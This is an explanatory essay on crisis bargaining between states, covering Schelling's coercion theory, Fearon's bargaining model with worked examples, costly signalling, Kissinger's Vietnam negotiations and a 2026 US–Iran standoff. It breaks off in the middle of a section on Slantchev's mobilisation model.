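# Force and negotiation in crisis bargaining: how military posture shapes diplomacy

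## What does it mean to combine force and negotiation in a crisis?

Crisis bargaining is negotiation between states when at least one of them threatens to use force. States can bargain in formal talks or tacitly, by moving ships and troops while the other side watches. Usually they do both. Diplomats might exchange drafts in one city while an aircraft carrier changes course a thousand miles away, and each government tries to work out how the carrier's movement affects the negotiations.

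Force posture is the size, position and readiness of a state's forces at a given time. In *Military Threats*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev observes that states mostly use their forces indirectly, as a presence in the background of negotiations. Slantchev calls physical steps such as putting units on alert, recalling reservists and sending out the navy "military moves", and they are menacing even when nobody voices a threat. To coerce an opponent with a military threat, a state must convince it that refusing the demand is likely enough to lead to violence, and that fighting would be bad enough compared with conceding. The second condition matters because a government can fully believe that an attack is coming and still prefer the attack to the terms on offer.

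### Brute force and the power to hurt

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling drew the distinction on which most later work rests, between taking something by brute force and making someone hand it over. Brute force depends on being stronger than whatever stands in the way, regardless of what the enemy wants. Making someone hand a thing over depends on the power to hurt. Schelling wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power" because hurting people gains nothing directly. Burning a village, for example, does not deliver the tribute and is useful only if the next village pays to avoid the same fate.

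Unlike brute force, which succeeds when a state uses it, the power to hurt works best in reserve, because the victim gives in to avoid damage still to come. Schelling's example is the American capture of Mexico City in 1847. The army did little harm there, and the United States traded the capital back for everything it wanted from the war. Nobody had to spell out what might happen to the city, because the Mexican government had already seen the shelling of Vera Cruz.

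Each side's military strength also offsets the other's, so at most one army can overpower the other. But two states can easily hurt each other at the same time, and one side's suffering does not relieve the other's.

The same act can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. The German attack at Verdun in 1916 was brute force if it was meant to remove French infantry as a military obstacle, but coercion if it was meant to make the loss of so many sons unbearable, so that France would give in. Commanders can have both motives, and Schelling did not claim that they always knew which of the two they were attempting.

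Coercion works only if the victim knows what the coercer wants and believes that giving it will stop the pain. A believable promise to stop is called an assurance, and without one the victim has no reason to comply. The two sides' interests also cannot be wholly opposed. The concession must hurt the victim less than the punishment would, and the coercer must value it more than the pleasure of inflicting the punishment.

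Schelling did not claim that this always works. In both world wars, blockade and bombing were too weak to decide the outcome in Europe, so the victors had to defeat the enemy's armies first. Nuclear weapons made it possible for a state to do terrible damage to an enemy without first defeating its forces.

### Deterrence, compellence and leverage

Deterrence is the use of threats to stop an opponent from doing something. Compellence, a term Schelling coined in *The Art of Commitment*, is the use of threats to make an opponent do something or undo what it has already done. Coercive diplomacy is the common name for a state's attempt to compel an opponent through threats or limited force, usually combined with offers, in the hope of avoiding full war.

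Deterrence and compellence differ in who has to move first. To deter, a state sets up its threat, such as a minefield, and waits. If the enemy never comes, the threat has worked and the state has paid only for the mines. To compel, a state must start something that will stop only when the other side acts. Schelling illustrates the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a road blocks it and leaves anyone approaching to decide whether to crash. Threatening to ram a parked car to make its driver move is much harder, because the threatening driver must go so fast that only the other driver can prevent the collision.

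Compellence also needs a deadline, because otherwise the adversary can keep putting off compliance. Without one, Schelling wrote, the action is "only a posture, or a ceremony with no consequences". It needs clearer assurances than deterrence does, too, because a demand to go back, unlike a demand to stop, leaves open how far. A state that retreats one mile has to wonder whether it will then be told to retreat another.

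This suggests that forces that merely stand and wait may struggle to extract concessions, but the same chapter describes a kind of steady pressure that does compel. A landlord who cuts off the water and electricity gets the tenant out more slowly than one who sends in thugs, but with less risk of a fight. A blockade works in a similar way, because the damage accumulates until the blockaded side decides to give in. In June 1945, when French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army depended completely on those supplies, and the pressure worked. The supply cut did a little more harm each day, which troops waiting in their barracks may not do.

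Leverage is the ability to make an opponent prefer a concession to continued disagreement, and both sides can have it at once. In September 2026, about seven months into a war between the United States and Iran, the Americans were blockading Iran's economy while Iran kept closed to free passage the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil. Both could inflict harm, but neither could force the other to stop. According to Reuters sources cited in MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026), the big obstacle in the talks was that neither wanted to give up its leverage first.

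### The bargaining range

Coercion can be understood as finding a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a deal always exists.

Take two states, A and B, disputing a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and B wins it with probability 0.4. War costs each of them 0.1, win or lose. On average, then, war is worth this much:

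- to A: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5
- to B: 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3

A will refuse any share below 0.5. B must keep at least 0.3, so it will concede at most 0.7. The bargaining range is the set of splits that both sides prefer to fighting, here those that give A between 0.5 and 0.7. If *p* is A's chance of victory and *c*(A) and *c*(B) are the two sides' costs of war, the range runs from *p* − *c*(A) to *p* + *c*(B). Its width is the sum of the two costs, here 0.2, which is the value the two sides save by not fighting. The range exists even if A is strong and expects to profit from a war.

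A state judges the losses from fighting relative to what is at stake. The same number of casualties will seem small to a state that cares enormously about a province and large to one that barely wants it. Resolve, which is how much loss and risk a state will bear rather than concede, therefore depends on how much the state values what is in dispute.

Fearon's result needs three assumptions: there is some true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it; leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake; and the prize can be divided finely. The third seems the weakest, since some prizes, such as a throne, can't be split. Fearon answers that states can usually add money or link the dispute to other issues, and that domestic politics is often what prevents them. Robert Powell (2006) argues that supposedly indivisible prizes are not a separate explanation of war, and that the problem in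 such cases is whether the parties can commit themselves to a deal.

The range can also illustrate what a military posture might do. Suppose A moves in enough troops to raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7, with costs unchanged. Both limits rise, and the range becomes 0.6 to 0.8. If A instead raises B's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.2 without changing its own odds, the range becomes 0.5 to 0.8. The first change affects the negotiation through brute force, by altering who would be likely to win, and the second through the power to hurt. B's worst acceptable deal is the same in both cases, but A's is better in the first because only the reinforcements improve what A can expect from a war.

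None of this determines where in the range the two sides will settle. If A knew B's costs exactly and could make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, it would ask for 0.7 in the original example and get it, but governments rarely know an opponent's costs exactly.

### Why states fight anyway

Fearon argues that wars happen mainly because states know things about themselves that they cannot credibly tell each other, and because they cannot always trust each other to keep a bargain.

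In the example, if secret information about its own strength leads B to believe that it would win with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4, B now wants at least 0.6 of the prize. A still wants at least 0.5. The prize is only 1, so no split satisfies both, and they may fight even though at least one of them must be wrong about its chances.

Uncertainty about resolve can do the same damage even when both sides agree on who would win. Say A thinks there is a 60% chance that war would cost B 0.3, and a 40% chance that it would cost B only 0.1. B will accept a demand of 0.7 in either case. A demand of 0.9 succeeds only if B's costs are high, and otherwise leads to a war worth 0.5 to A. On average, the larger demand gives A 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is more than the 0.7 it could get safely. If A is rational, it therefore demands 0.9 and accepts a 40% risk of war.

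B cannot solve this problem just by saying how much it is willing to suffer, because a B with high costs would give the same answer as a B with low ones to get a better deal. Fearon's example is July 1914, when Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already dismissed such warnings, telling the ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warnings were true, but a bluffing Russia would have issued them too. A costly action, such as mobilising an army, may be more convincing than words, though it can also bring war closer.

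A state sometimes has good reason to hide its military strength. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and they made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even, provided it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than the Russians realised, and proving this might have persuaded Russia to make concessions. But Japan could hardly reveal its plan of attack without ruining it. Just before the war, Slantchev notes, the Russian statesman Sergei Witte remarked that preparing for war does not make war inevitable.

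Better information does not solve the problem of trust, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Two states may agree on all the facts and still fail to settle because one is growing stronger and will be able to demand more later. The other fears a future attack less than the peace terms it would then have to accept.

Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in fighting is partly a matter of chance. If that is right, a single crisis is weak evidence about any posture, since a good policy can end in war and a reckless one can avoid it.

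### Reduce, hold, build up or use

A state that is negotiating can reduce its forces, hold them steady, build them up or use them. The United States did all four in less than six months during its 2026 conflict with Iran.

On 15 June, after the United States and Iran signed a preliminary agreement, a senior American official described a policy of holding steady: "The plan is to keep to the current force posture during the succeeding negotiations." Noury (2026) reported in *US won't soften military posture in Middle East despite Iran agreement* that nearly 50,000 troops and two aircraft carriers would stay in the region, and that any drawdown would depend on a satisfactory final deal and on Iran's compliance. Holding steady was only part of the policy, because the agreement also lifted the American naval blockade, so the United States stopped using some of the forces it kept in place.

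By early July, when the talks were in Doha, some reductions had begun. The Maritime Executive's *US Forces Still Poised in the Arabian Gulf Area* listed B-52 bombers leaving a base in England and F-16 fighters returning from Saudi Arabia to Italy, while the remaining forces stayed at high readiness. The agreement stalled that month. The Iranian negotiators had very little room to compromise, and hardliners at home were attacking them for talking at all, so it would be rash to attribute the stall to the aircraft withdrawals.

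The United States then returned to force, in the slow form that Schelling described, by re-imposing the blockade. Such a measure depends heavily on the other side's patience, as Iran's response shows. On 1 December, an official of the Revolutionary Guards' navy called the blockade a military action and said Iran might strike American military and civilian interests across the region, according to The Straits Times' *Iran will soon carry out plans to counter US blockade*.

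Meanwhile the build-up had resumed. Cook's *Map Shows US Military Buildup Around Iran as Third Carrier Arrives* (2026) reports that a third carrier reached the Middle East in mid-November, even as President Trump played down the prospect of renewed large-scale attacks. An Iranian planner could reasonably have read that combination as a threat, a precaution or a bluff. Then, on 1 December, Trump said that the United States was no longer looking for an agreement "in any way, shape or form", though Qatari mediators said that contacts were continuing (IBTimes UK, *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*). Coercion requires assurance that concessions will end the pressure. If Trump meant what he said, Iran no longer had that assurance about the blockade, but Iran could not be sure whether he meant it or was taking a negotiating position.

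The central question about posture is which of these four choices helps two states reach a settlement, and on whose terms. A state can do better on average even when it makes a settlement less likely. In the worked example, A gets a better average result by demanding 0.9 than by making the safe demand of 0.7, but the higher demand leads to war 40% of the time.

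## What did Kissinger object to, and did his own talks with Hanoi bear him out?

Henry Kissinger was a professor of government at Harvard until January 1969, when he became President Nixon's national security adviser. For more than a decade he had complained that American governments chose their force posture for reasons unrelated to diplomacy and left diplomats to work with the result. He soon took charge of the talks that would end America's war in Vietnam, and his four years of bargaining with North Vietnam give an unusually good chance to compare his theory with his practice.

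### Two phases or one process

In *Force and Diplomacy in the Nuclear Age* (1956), Kissinger attacked two slogans of the Eisenhower years. "Massive retaliation" was the threat to answer Communist aggression with all-out nuclear war, which was hard to believe in any dispute that didn't threaten national survival. "There is no alternative to peace" was Eisenhower's own phrase, and Soviet leaders who took it literally had no reason to concede anything. Neither slogan gave American diplomats much leverage in an ordinary dispute. "Force and diplomacy are not discrete realms," Kissinger wrote, because the possibility of force had always been the final pressure in a negotiation.

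Kissinger's main evidence was the decade after 1945, when the United States had the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union could do little to strike back at American territory. Moscow still consolidated its hold on Eastern Europe and built its own nuclear stockpile, and the Communists won China. Kissinger blamed a habit he traced to the First World War, when general staffs planned for total victory and governments could no longer name any lesser result they would accept. He argued that the Americans thought about the bomb in the same way, as a weapon for winning a total war, and did not know how to use it to gain concessions.

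Kissinger's remedy was a range of smaller military options, including limited nuclear war with low-yield weapons. That proposal has held up poorly, because he expected that any future war would probably be nuclear, and the Vietnam War, which he later had to negotiate a way out of, was not. He kept his diagnosis of the problem, which doesn't depend on the remedy.

The 1957 book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* also argued that Americans saw peace as the absence of struggle, while Soviet leaders saw it as one of the forms struggle took. Lenin had underlined the passage in which the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz describes war as a continuation of politics. Kissinger concluded from Mao Zedong's writings on protracted war that the side less eager for a settlement can shift the balance in its favor by waiting. He also thought it a mistake to break off diplomatic contact once fighting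 began, since that was when a government most needed to tell its enemy what a wider war would bring and what terms were available.

By the time he turned to Vietnam, the argument had roughly this form:

1. American governments treat war and negotiation as successive phases. The soldiers win, or stop, and then the diplomats begin.
2. Their Communist opponents treat the two as a single process, in which a battle is also a move in the talks.
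3. So American commanders place their forces for purely military reasons, and when talks begin those forces are badly placed to support them.

Kissinger attributed Washington's failure to correct the mistake to the bureaucracy. Officials who opposed negotiations equated them with surrender and would discuss only the terms of the enemy's capitulation. Those who favoured negotiations also avoided drafting a position, because they wanted freedom to manoeuvre in the talks. A president could therefore announce that he was ready to talk before his government had decided what it wanted.

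The first premise is too strong. In September 1967, President Johnson tried to trade military pressure for diplomacy by offering to stop bombing North Vietnam if this would lead promptly to productive discussions. Kissinger's evidence better supports the narrower claim that the Americans linked the bombing to the talks but didn't do the same with the half a million soldiers they had on the ground.

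### The view from outside government

Johnson had said repeatedly that he would negotiate unconditionally, at any time and in any place. Kissinger, in *Central Issues of American Foreign Policy* (1968), pointed out that this left the timing to the North Vietnamese government in Hanoi, which could wait until the Americans looked weak. Such an offer makes sense only if one's forces are always ready to support a negotiation, and American commanders had deployed theirs without regard to the offer.

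Kissinger (1969) wrote in *The Vietnam Negotiations* that about 80% of American forces were in areas with less than 4% of the population, mostly along the frontiers and in the Central Highlands, where they hunted North Vietnamese regular units. More than 90% of the people lived on the coastal plain and in the Mekong Delta. The South Vietnamese government in Saigon could send troops almost anywhere there by day, but at night much of that population answered to the Viet Cong, the southern Communist guerrillas.

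Kissinger argued that full control of 60% of the country would have been worth more in negotiations than 60% control of all of it. Partial control was worth very little in a guerrilla war. The government had to protect people nearly all the time (Kissinger guessed well over 90%) before they would risk siding with it, while the guerrillas needed only an occasional assassination to show that it couldn't protect them. Saigon could have kept a securely held region if the talks failed, so it wouldn't have had to accept as bad a deal. A ceasefire would also have been much simpler with a line on the map and unchallenged control behind it.

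Kissinger raised a good objection to this in the same article. He warned that a ceasefire barring Saigon from some areas would amount to partition, and that the Vietnamese, who watched the balance of forces closely, would desert any side that seemed to be losing. Giving up 40% of the country might have led them to desert Saigon. The concentrated deployment may well have been the better bargaining position, but it is hard to see how Saigon could have accepted it while fighting for the whole South.

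His other example was North Korea's capture of the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, in January 1968. The United States called up 13,000 reservists and moved an aircraft carrier to waters off Korea. Kissinger asked whether the call-up meant that the Americans were about to act or that they were overextended, and whether the carrier signalled retaliation or was for show.

This problem differs from the one in Vietnam. Washington had connected force with diplomacy, since it moved the carrier solely to affect what North Korea did. But the move could mean two opposite things, and better planning would not necessarily have fixed that.

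Kissinger partly admitted this in the same essay, where he wrote that "power no longer translates automatically into influence". He thought a radio transmitter might put more pressure on a country with a weak government than a squadron of B-52 bombers would. Using force had once set a precedent that made the next threat more believable, but it had become self-limiting, because after Vietnam the American public would be less willing to fight such a war again. If so, a government can position its forces well and still win few concessions.

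Kissinger's own plan, published in the month he took office, was for Washington and Hanoi to negotiate a staged withdrawal of both their armies while the South Vietnamese settled their politics among themselves. He reasoned that Hanoi could not drive the Americans out, so it would have to negotiate their departure. If Hanoi refused, he wrote, the United States should reduce its casualties, strengthen Saigon's army and gradually withdraw some American troops anyway. This fallback weakened the plan, because it gave Hanoi less reason to make concessions in return for a withdrawal that it could expect to begin regardless.

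### The bombing halt and the withdrawals

Johnson announced a complete halt to the bombing of North Vietnam on 31 October 1968. Kissinger was still a private citizen, though officials often consulted him. The two sides had taken six months to agree on the halt. Hanoi insisted that it be unconditional, while Washington wanted restraint in return, including respect for the demilitarised zone between North and South and no attacks on southern cities. In the end Washington said publicly what it would regard as taking advantage of the halt, and Hanoi never formally accepted any of those conditions.

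Kissinger thought this was a sound way to settle the matter because no court could enforce an agreement that North Vietnam signed, and Hanoi's fear of renewed bombing was a better safeguard. But he also saw that restarting the bombing might be very difficult politically.

The talks that followed yielded virtually nothing in 174 public sessions, according to Sebenius and Kogan's *Henry Kissinger's Negotiation Campaign to End the Vietnam War* (2016). But Hanoi was still under a good deal of pressure, because the ground war in the South continued and, from March 1969, the United States was also bombing North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia. So the lack of progress doesn't show that the halt had removed Hanoi's reason to bargain.

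The real negotiating took place in secret, between Kissinger and Le Duc Tho, a member of the Politburo, the committee that ruled North Vietnam. Sebenius and Kogan, who rely heavily on Kissinger's own books, trace a series of American offers:

- April 1970: both armies leave South Vietnam within sixteen months.
- September 1970: no American force stays behind afterwards.
- May 1971: the Americans leave, and the North Vietnamese troops already in the South may stay if Hanoi stops infiltrating through Laos and Cambodia.
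- August 1971: the Americans leave while Hanoi releases its prisoners, instead of waiting until it has released them.

Hanoi turned down all four. It wanted the United States to remove South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, as American forces withdrew, and Nixon and Kissinger would not do that to an ally.

Meanwhile, the United States was withdrawing its troops. Almost 550,000 Americans were serving in the war when Nixon was elected. He announced the first cut, of 25,000, in June 1969 and one of 150,000 in April 1970, and only 27,000 troops were left after the cut of August 1972. The withdrawals were meant to keep the American public from turning against the war altogether, and Hanoi made no concessions in return for them.

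By the standard Kissinger had set in January 1969, withdrawing troops in stages without getting anything in return was a serious mistake, because the army's presence was the one thing Hanoi had to negotiate about. It was also close to the fault he had found in Johnson's generals, since Washington was again deciding troop deployments separately from the negotiations, this time for domestic reasons. Each American offer in the secret talks was to extend a withdrawal that Hanoi could already see happening.

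The defence is that keeping a larger army in Vietnam was not politically possible. By Sebenius and Kogan's count, Congress passed 72 non-binding resolutions demanding withdrawal in 1971 and another 35 in 1972. If Nixon had kept half a million men there as a bargaining chip, Congress might have forced him to withdraw them. Hardt, in *The Prophet as Statesman*, a study mainly of Kissinger's arms talks with Moscow, makes the related criticism that Kissinger recognised the limits on American power in theory but ignored them in practice. Hardt adds that Kissinger had concluded in his early work that Metternich and Castlereagh, the statesmen he most admired, were both defeated by their own countries' domestic structures. In Vietnam he could hardly ignore such limits, but his theory did not account for them. It treats force posture as a government's choice, although a democracy may be able to sustain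 a given posture for only a year or two.

Nixon and Kissinger tried to make up for the troop withdrawals with aircraft and ships, which did not count towards the troop totals. Aircraft could punish North Vietnam and break up a conventional attack, but they could not guard a village at night. The Americans therefore kept what Schelling called the power to hurt, but gave up much of their ability to hold things by force.

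### Why Hanoi moved in 1972

On 30 March 1972, North Vietnam launched a major offensive against the South. In May, Nixon mined Haiphong harbour to cut off Soviet supplies and bombed the roads and railways from China. In the same announcement, he offered to withdraw all American troops within four months, and he did not make a North Vietnamese withdrawal a condition for ending the bombing. Kissinger had been recommending this combination of force and terms since the 1950s.

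Kissinger was also trying to influence Hanoi's suppliers. Moscow badly wanted West Germany to ratify a treaty normalising relations between them, and it believed that American support would be crucial. Kissinger hinted that Vietnam was putting that support at risk. According to Sebenius and Kogan, he privately doubted that Washington could do much to influence the West German vote. He had once written that a bluff the opponent takes seriously is more useful than a serious threat the opponent takes for a bluff, and he seems to have applied that idea here. The Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov later said that the German question had mattered more to Moscow than Kissinger's opening to China. The Soviet leaders went ahead with their summit with Nixon despite the mining and put some pressure on Hanoi to be more flexible.

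On 8 October 1972, Tho dropped the demand that the Americans remove Thieu. The draft agreement provided for a ceasefire, an American withdrawal, the return of prisoners and an end to infiltration through Laos and Cambodia. It did not require the North Vietnamese troops in the South to leave.

This is the best evidence in the record that force worked. In May 1971 the Americans had offered to let those troops stay, and Hanoi had refused. Sixteen months later it accepted very similar terms. In between, Hanoi's offensive had failed to bring down the South, American bombers had attacked its supply routes, and its patrons had become less dependable.

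All of that happened at once, so nobody can say how much the bombing contributed on its own. The concessions were also unequal. Hanoi dropped its demand for Thieu's immediate removal, but it could try to remove him later with the army it kept in the South. The United States agreed to withdraw its forces and was very unlikely ever to send them back.

### What the December bombing gained

On 26 October Kissinger told reporters that "peace is at hand." Time's *Nixon and Kissinger* recounts that he predicted one more session of three or four days would complete the agreement. But Thieu had already rejected the draft, mainly because it left somewhere between 140,000 and 300,000 North Vietnamese troops in South Vietnam. Nixon told Kissinger to go back to Paris and argue for Thieu's 69 proposed changes.

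The historical notes to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* series cover the next weeks almost day by day and include messages from both sides. The Politburo concluded that the Americans were reopening a finished agreement, and it brought back demands of its own. On 25 November Kissinger warned Tho that a breakdown would mean military action on a scale not yet contemplated. On 4 December Tho offered to return to the October text with no changes by either side.

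That offer meant the United States could have had the October terms without any more bombing. Kissinger told Nixon that accepting it was impossible. He argued that Thieu could not survive such a show of impotence, and that if Hanoi saw Washington accept the offer, it would not expect Washington to enforce anything later.

Then the talks made progress. On 9 December Kissinger sent Nixon a list of improvements since October and called them no mean achievement, "considering we had no chips to play with". The main terms compare with the text the parties signed in January as follows.

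| Issue | October draft | 9 December, before the bombing | Signed in January 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieu's government | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| North Vietnamese troops in the South | No duty to leave | No duty to leave | No duty to leave |
| American troops and prisoners | Troops leave, prisoners come home | Same | Same |
| Council to help carry out the settlement | Text includes the phrase "administrative structure", which could suggest a government | Phrase deleted | Phrase absent |
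| Demilitarised zone | No sentence obliging both sides to respect it | Hanoi is trying to weaken the sentence it accepted in November | Sentence kept, with civilian movement across the zone left to later talks |
| Laos and Cambodia | Weaker provisions | Duty to respect the Geneva agreements | Duty to respect the Geneva agreements |

Kissinger's list also included a better clause on replacing Saigon's weapons and a ceasefire in Laos closer in time to the one in Vietnam. The delay had also given Thieu about a billion dollars in military aid and some weeks to prepare.

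By then the only large issue left in the text was the demilitarised zone, and Hanoi would not give way on it. Tho and his colleague Xuan Thuy warned the Politburo that its wording would probably lead the Americans to suspend the talks and launch heavy attacks for a time, and they recommended settling. The Politburo told them to hold firm, apparently because it preferred bombing to the terms on offer or did not believe the warning. As the round collapsed, Kissinger complained that "we have no leverage on Hanoi or Saigon" and recommended new mines and B-52 strikes.

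The United States bombed North Vietnam from 18 to 29 December. Tho met Kissinger again on 8 January and the next day agreed to sign. Sebenius and Kogan describe the result as largely unchanged from the version before Christmas. The clearest difference is in the clause on the demilitarised zone. In December, Tho had refused to include the word "civil" in the sentence about movement across the zone, but Article 15 of the signed agreement refers to "civilian movement". Under that wording, Hanoi at least had no legal excuse for marching soldiers through the zone.

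This seems a small gain from eleven days of B-52 raids, and Nixon had not treated the point as vital. Shortly after the 9 December session, Kissinger's deputy Alexander Haig reported that if every compromise on the zone failed, the president would be willing to "cave completely" and hope to persuade Thieu.

There are better arguments for the bombing than the text of the agreement. The gains of early December came after Kissinger's warning of 25 November, so the prospect of bombing may have helped to produce them even though he felt he had nothing to bargain with. The raids also ended a delay that Kissinger believed Hanoi was deliberately prolonging because it expected Christmas and American opinion to protect it. An official told Time that Nixon had in mind how Eisenhower ended the Korean War. Kissinger blamed the length of that war's armistice talks on an early easing of military pressure.

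Sebenius and Kogan write that Nixon and Kissinger meant the bombing partly to persuade Thieu, in Saigon, of American resolve. His refusal had reopened the October draft, so to a considerable extent the United States bombed North Vietnam to settle a disagreement with South Vietnam. Thieu gave in later in January, after final efforts to persuade him, and the parties signed on 27 January. But Washington had also threatened to cut off all his aid, so his signature doesn't show that the bombing impressed him.

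### The "decent interval"

Many critics think the terms hardly mattered, because Nixon and Kissinger wanted only a "decent interval" between the American departure and the fall of Saigon, long enough that the defeat would not look like theirs.

Considerable evidence supports this. In January 1969, Kissinger had already written that if the United States removed outside forces and gained "a reasonable time for political consolidation", it would have done all it could for an ally short of permanent occupation. On 3 August 1972, the White House taping system recorded him telling Nixon that they needed a formula to hold things together for a year or two, after which Vietnam would be a backwater. The accords also left a hostile army inside South Vietnam. An opinion piece in The Hill raises the question of whether any other peace agreement has let one power keep its forces intact within its enemy's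 territory.

Kissinger's messages from Paris suggest instead that he and Nixon had not yet given up on South Vietnam. In a secret message on 7 December 1972, he told Nixon to expect no lasting peace, since Hanoi was only changing its methods, and said that the agreement would have little chance without "evident hair-trigger U.S. readiness" to enforce it. The United States bombed briefly in March and April 1973 in response to violations. Kissinger maintained for the rest of his life that Nixon would have done much more if Watergate had not crippled him.

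The disagreement is about whether Nixon and Kissinger's threat to intervene again was believable when they made it. In a message that Kissinger read to South Vietnamese diplomats on 25 November 1972, Nixon said that falling support in Congress left him no chance of continuing the war. He said this before Watergate had weakened him and just after he had won re-election in a landslide. An air campaign to punish violations would have required less from Congress than a continued war, so the promise to enforce the accords wasn't necessarily empty. But it depended on the same legislators, who had been losing patience for years. Nixon and Kissinger may have sincerely hoped to enforce the agreement while regarding an interval before Saigon fell as the least they could accept. The documents fit that mix of motives better than either motive alone.

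Kissinger's own negotiation with Hanoi supports his central point, that the position of forces shapes talks. In the report of 7 December he told Nixon that "the balance of existing forces cannot get us a better agreement". Hanoi's army was in the South and stayed there, while the American army was nearly gone and the agreement confirmed its departure. The United States could still punish North Vietnam from the air, but it had to renew that threat each time Hanoi broke the terms. In June 1973 Congress voted to end American military action in Indochina after 15 August. North Vietnam captured Saigon on 30 April 1975.

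## How does moving forces change what an opponent will concede?

Kissinger's warnings to Le Duc Tho carried some weight because the United States backed them with bombers. Russia's failed warnings of July 1914 illustrate that words alone are weak evidence of resolve, because a bluffing government would say the same thing.

Trager (2024), however, argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that even a private threat that requires no sacrifice can convey resolve, because it changes how the other side sees the state making it. The other side might arm in response, for example, and a state that cares little about the dispute won't want to run that risk. But some resolved states in Trager's model keep quiet about their resolve, which can lead to war.

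### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal that a government can use to back its words. The government bears the cost of a sunk-cost signal whatever happens next, so the signal doesn't change its incentives to fight or give way. The pure case would be burning money. A hand-tying signal has no cost when it is sent but makes backing down later worse for the government. For example, a leader who publicly vows to defend an ally and then fails to do so may lose support among voters, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost.

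In Fearon's model, no state bluffs with either kind of signal. With sunk costs, a state that would fight spends more than a bluffer would find worthwhile. With tied hands, it commits itself so strongly that any state in the same position would rather fight than retreat. States do better on average by tying their hands, since they are penalised only if they back down, but this also creates a greater risk of war. Fearon recognised that the absence of bluffing was puzzling, because real governments sometimes bluff.

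It is also unclear how often governments tie their hands. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues, mainly from Cold War evidence, that leaders avoid doing so because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. Fearon's result about averages doesn't really address this, because a government facing a nuclear opponent may never get the chance to make up for one bad outcome with several good ones.

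Few real signals involve only one of Fearon's two kinds of cost. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more by classifying costs by whether a state incurs them now or later, and by whether they depend on what it does next. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, come later whatever the state does. Reducible costs are incurred at the start, but the state can partly recover them by carrying out its threat. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a threat more believable even when they were low, while the other three kinds did so only when they were high.

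### Why mobilisation does both

Mobilisation was political scientists' usual example of a sunk cost, though Fearon had earlier doubted that the expense was large enough to convince anyone. Slantchev (2005) argues in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising also ties a state's hands. Armies mobilise to be readier to fight, not to spend money, and being readier improves their odds of winning, which makes war more attractive compared with giving way.

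The basic case from earlier can illustrate this. A would win a war with probability 0.6, war costs each side 0.1, and B offers A 0.55 of the prize. The table compares four things A might do before answering:

- It does nothing.
- It burns money, spending 0.03 on something useless.
- It vows in public to take no less than 0.6, and breaking the vow would cost it 0.1.
- It mobilises, which costs 0.03 and raises its chance of winning to 0.7.

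| A's move | A's result if it accepts 0.55 | A's result if it fights | Most that B would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Burns money | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Makes a vow | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Mobilises | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

After burning money, A still prefers accepting 0.55 to fighting. After the vow it prefers to fight, but B's prospects in a war are no worse, so B will concede no more than before. Mobilising makes A refuse 0.55 and also cuts B's chance of winning to 0.3, so the bargaining range rises from 0.5–0.7 to 0.6–0.8. The 0.03 A has spent doesn't affect the range, because A cannot recover it by either fighting or settling.

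The same mobilisation can bring A a better deal or a war, depending on whether B understands what the troops have changed. If it does, B will offer at least 0.6 and can keep as much as 0.4. But if B thinks the troops are mostly for show and have raised A's chance of winning only to 0.62, it will expect A to get just 0.52 from a war and see no reason to improve on 0.55. A then attacks, and B ends up with 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

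Even then, A can expect 0.57 from the war, slightly more than the 0.55 it turned down. But if B had offered 0.58, A would have done better not to mobilise, because it would have accepted that offer. Once A has mobilised, the 0.03 is lost whether or not it fights, so it compares 0.58 with the 0.6 it expects from fighting. It therefore goes to war and ends up with 0.57.

### Slantchev's model

In Slantchev's model both sides choose how much to mobilise, and one of them has a secret. A defender holds some territory that a challenger wants. Everyone knows how much the defender values it, but only the challenger knows how much the challenger does. In the numerical examples, the defender thinks that any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The game then runs as follows:

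1. The defender decides how much to spend on forces. Spending nothing means giving up the territory.
2. The challenger sees those forces and either drops the matter or mobilises as much as it likes.
3. The defender sees the challenger's forces and gives up, attacks or stands firm.
4. If the defender stands firm, the challenger backs down or attacks.

Neither side recovers what it spends on forces, and each loses a further fixed amount if there is a war. Each side's chance of winning is roughly its share of the forces mobilised, so a side that mobilises 0.3 against 0.1 would win about three times in four. In the version discussed here, defending is slightly easier than attacking, so the defender never strikes first.

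Mobilising ties the challenger's hands at the last step, when it chooses whether to attack. If *v* is the value it puts on the territory, *p* its chance of winning and *c* its cost of fighting, it attacks when *v* × *p* is at least *c*. The money it spent on mobilising doesn't affect this choice, because that money is gone whether it attacks or retreats. But the extra troops raise *p*, so a challenger that would have retreated with a small army may attack with a large one.

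### When a bluff works

Slantchev works through two cases. In both, the territory is worth 0.6 to the defender and a war would cost it 0.2.

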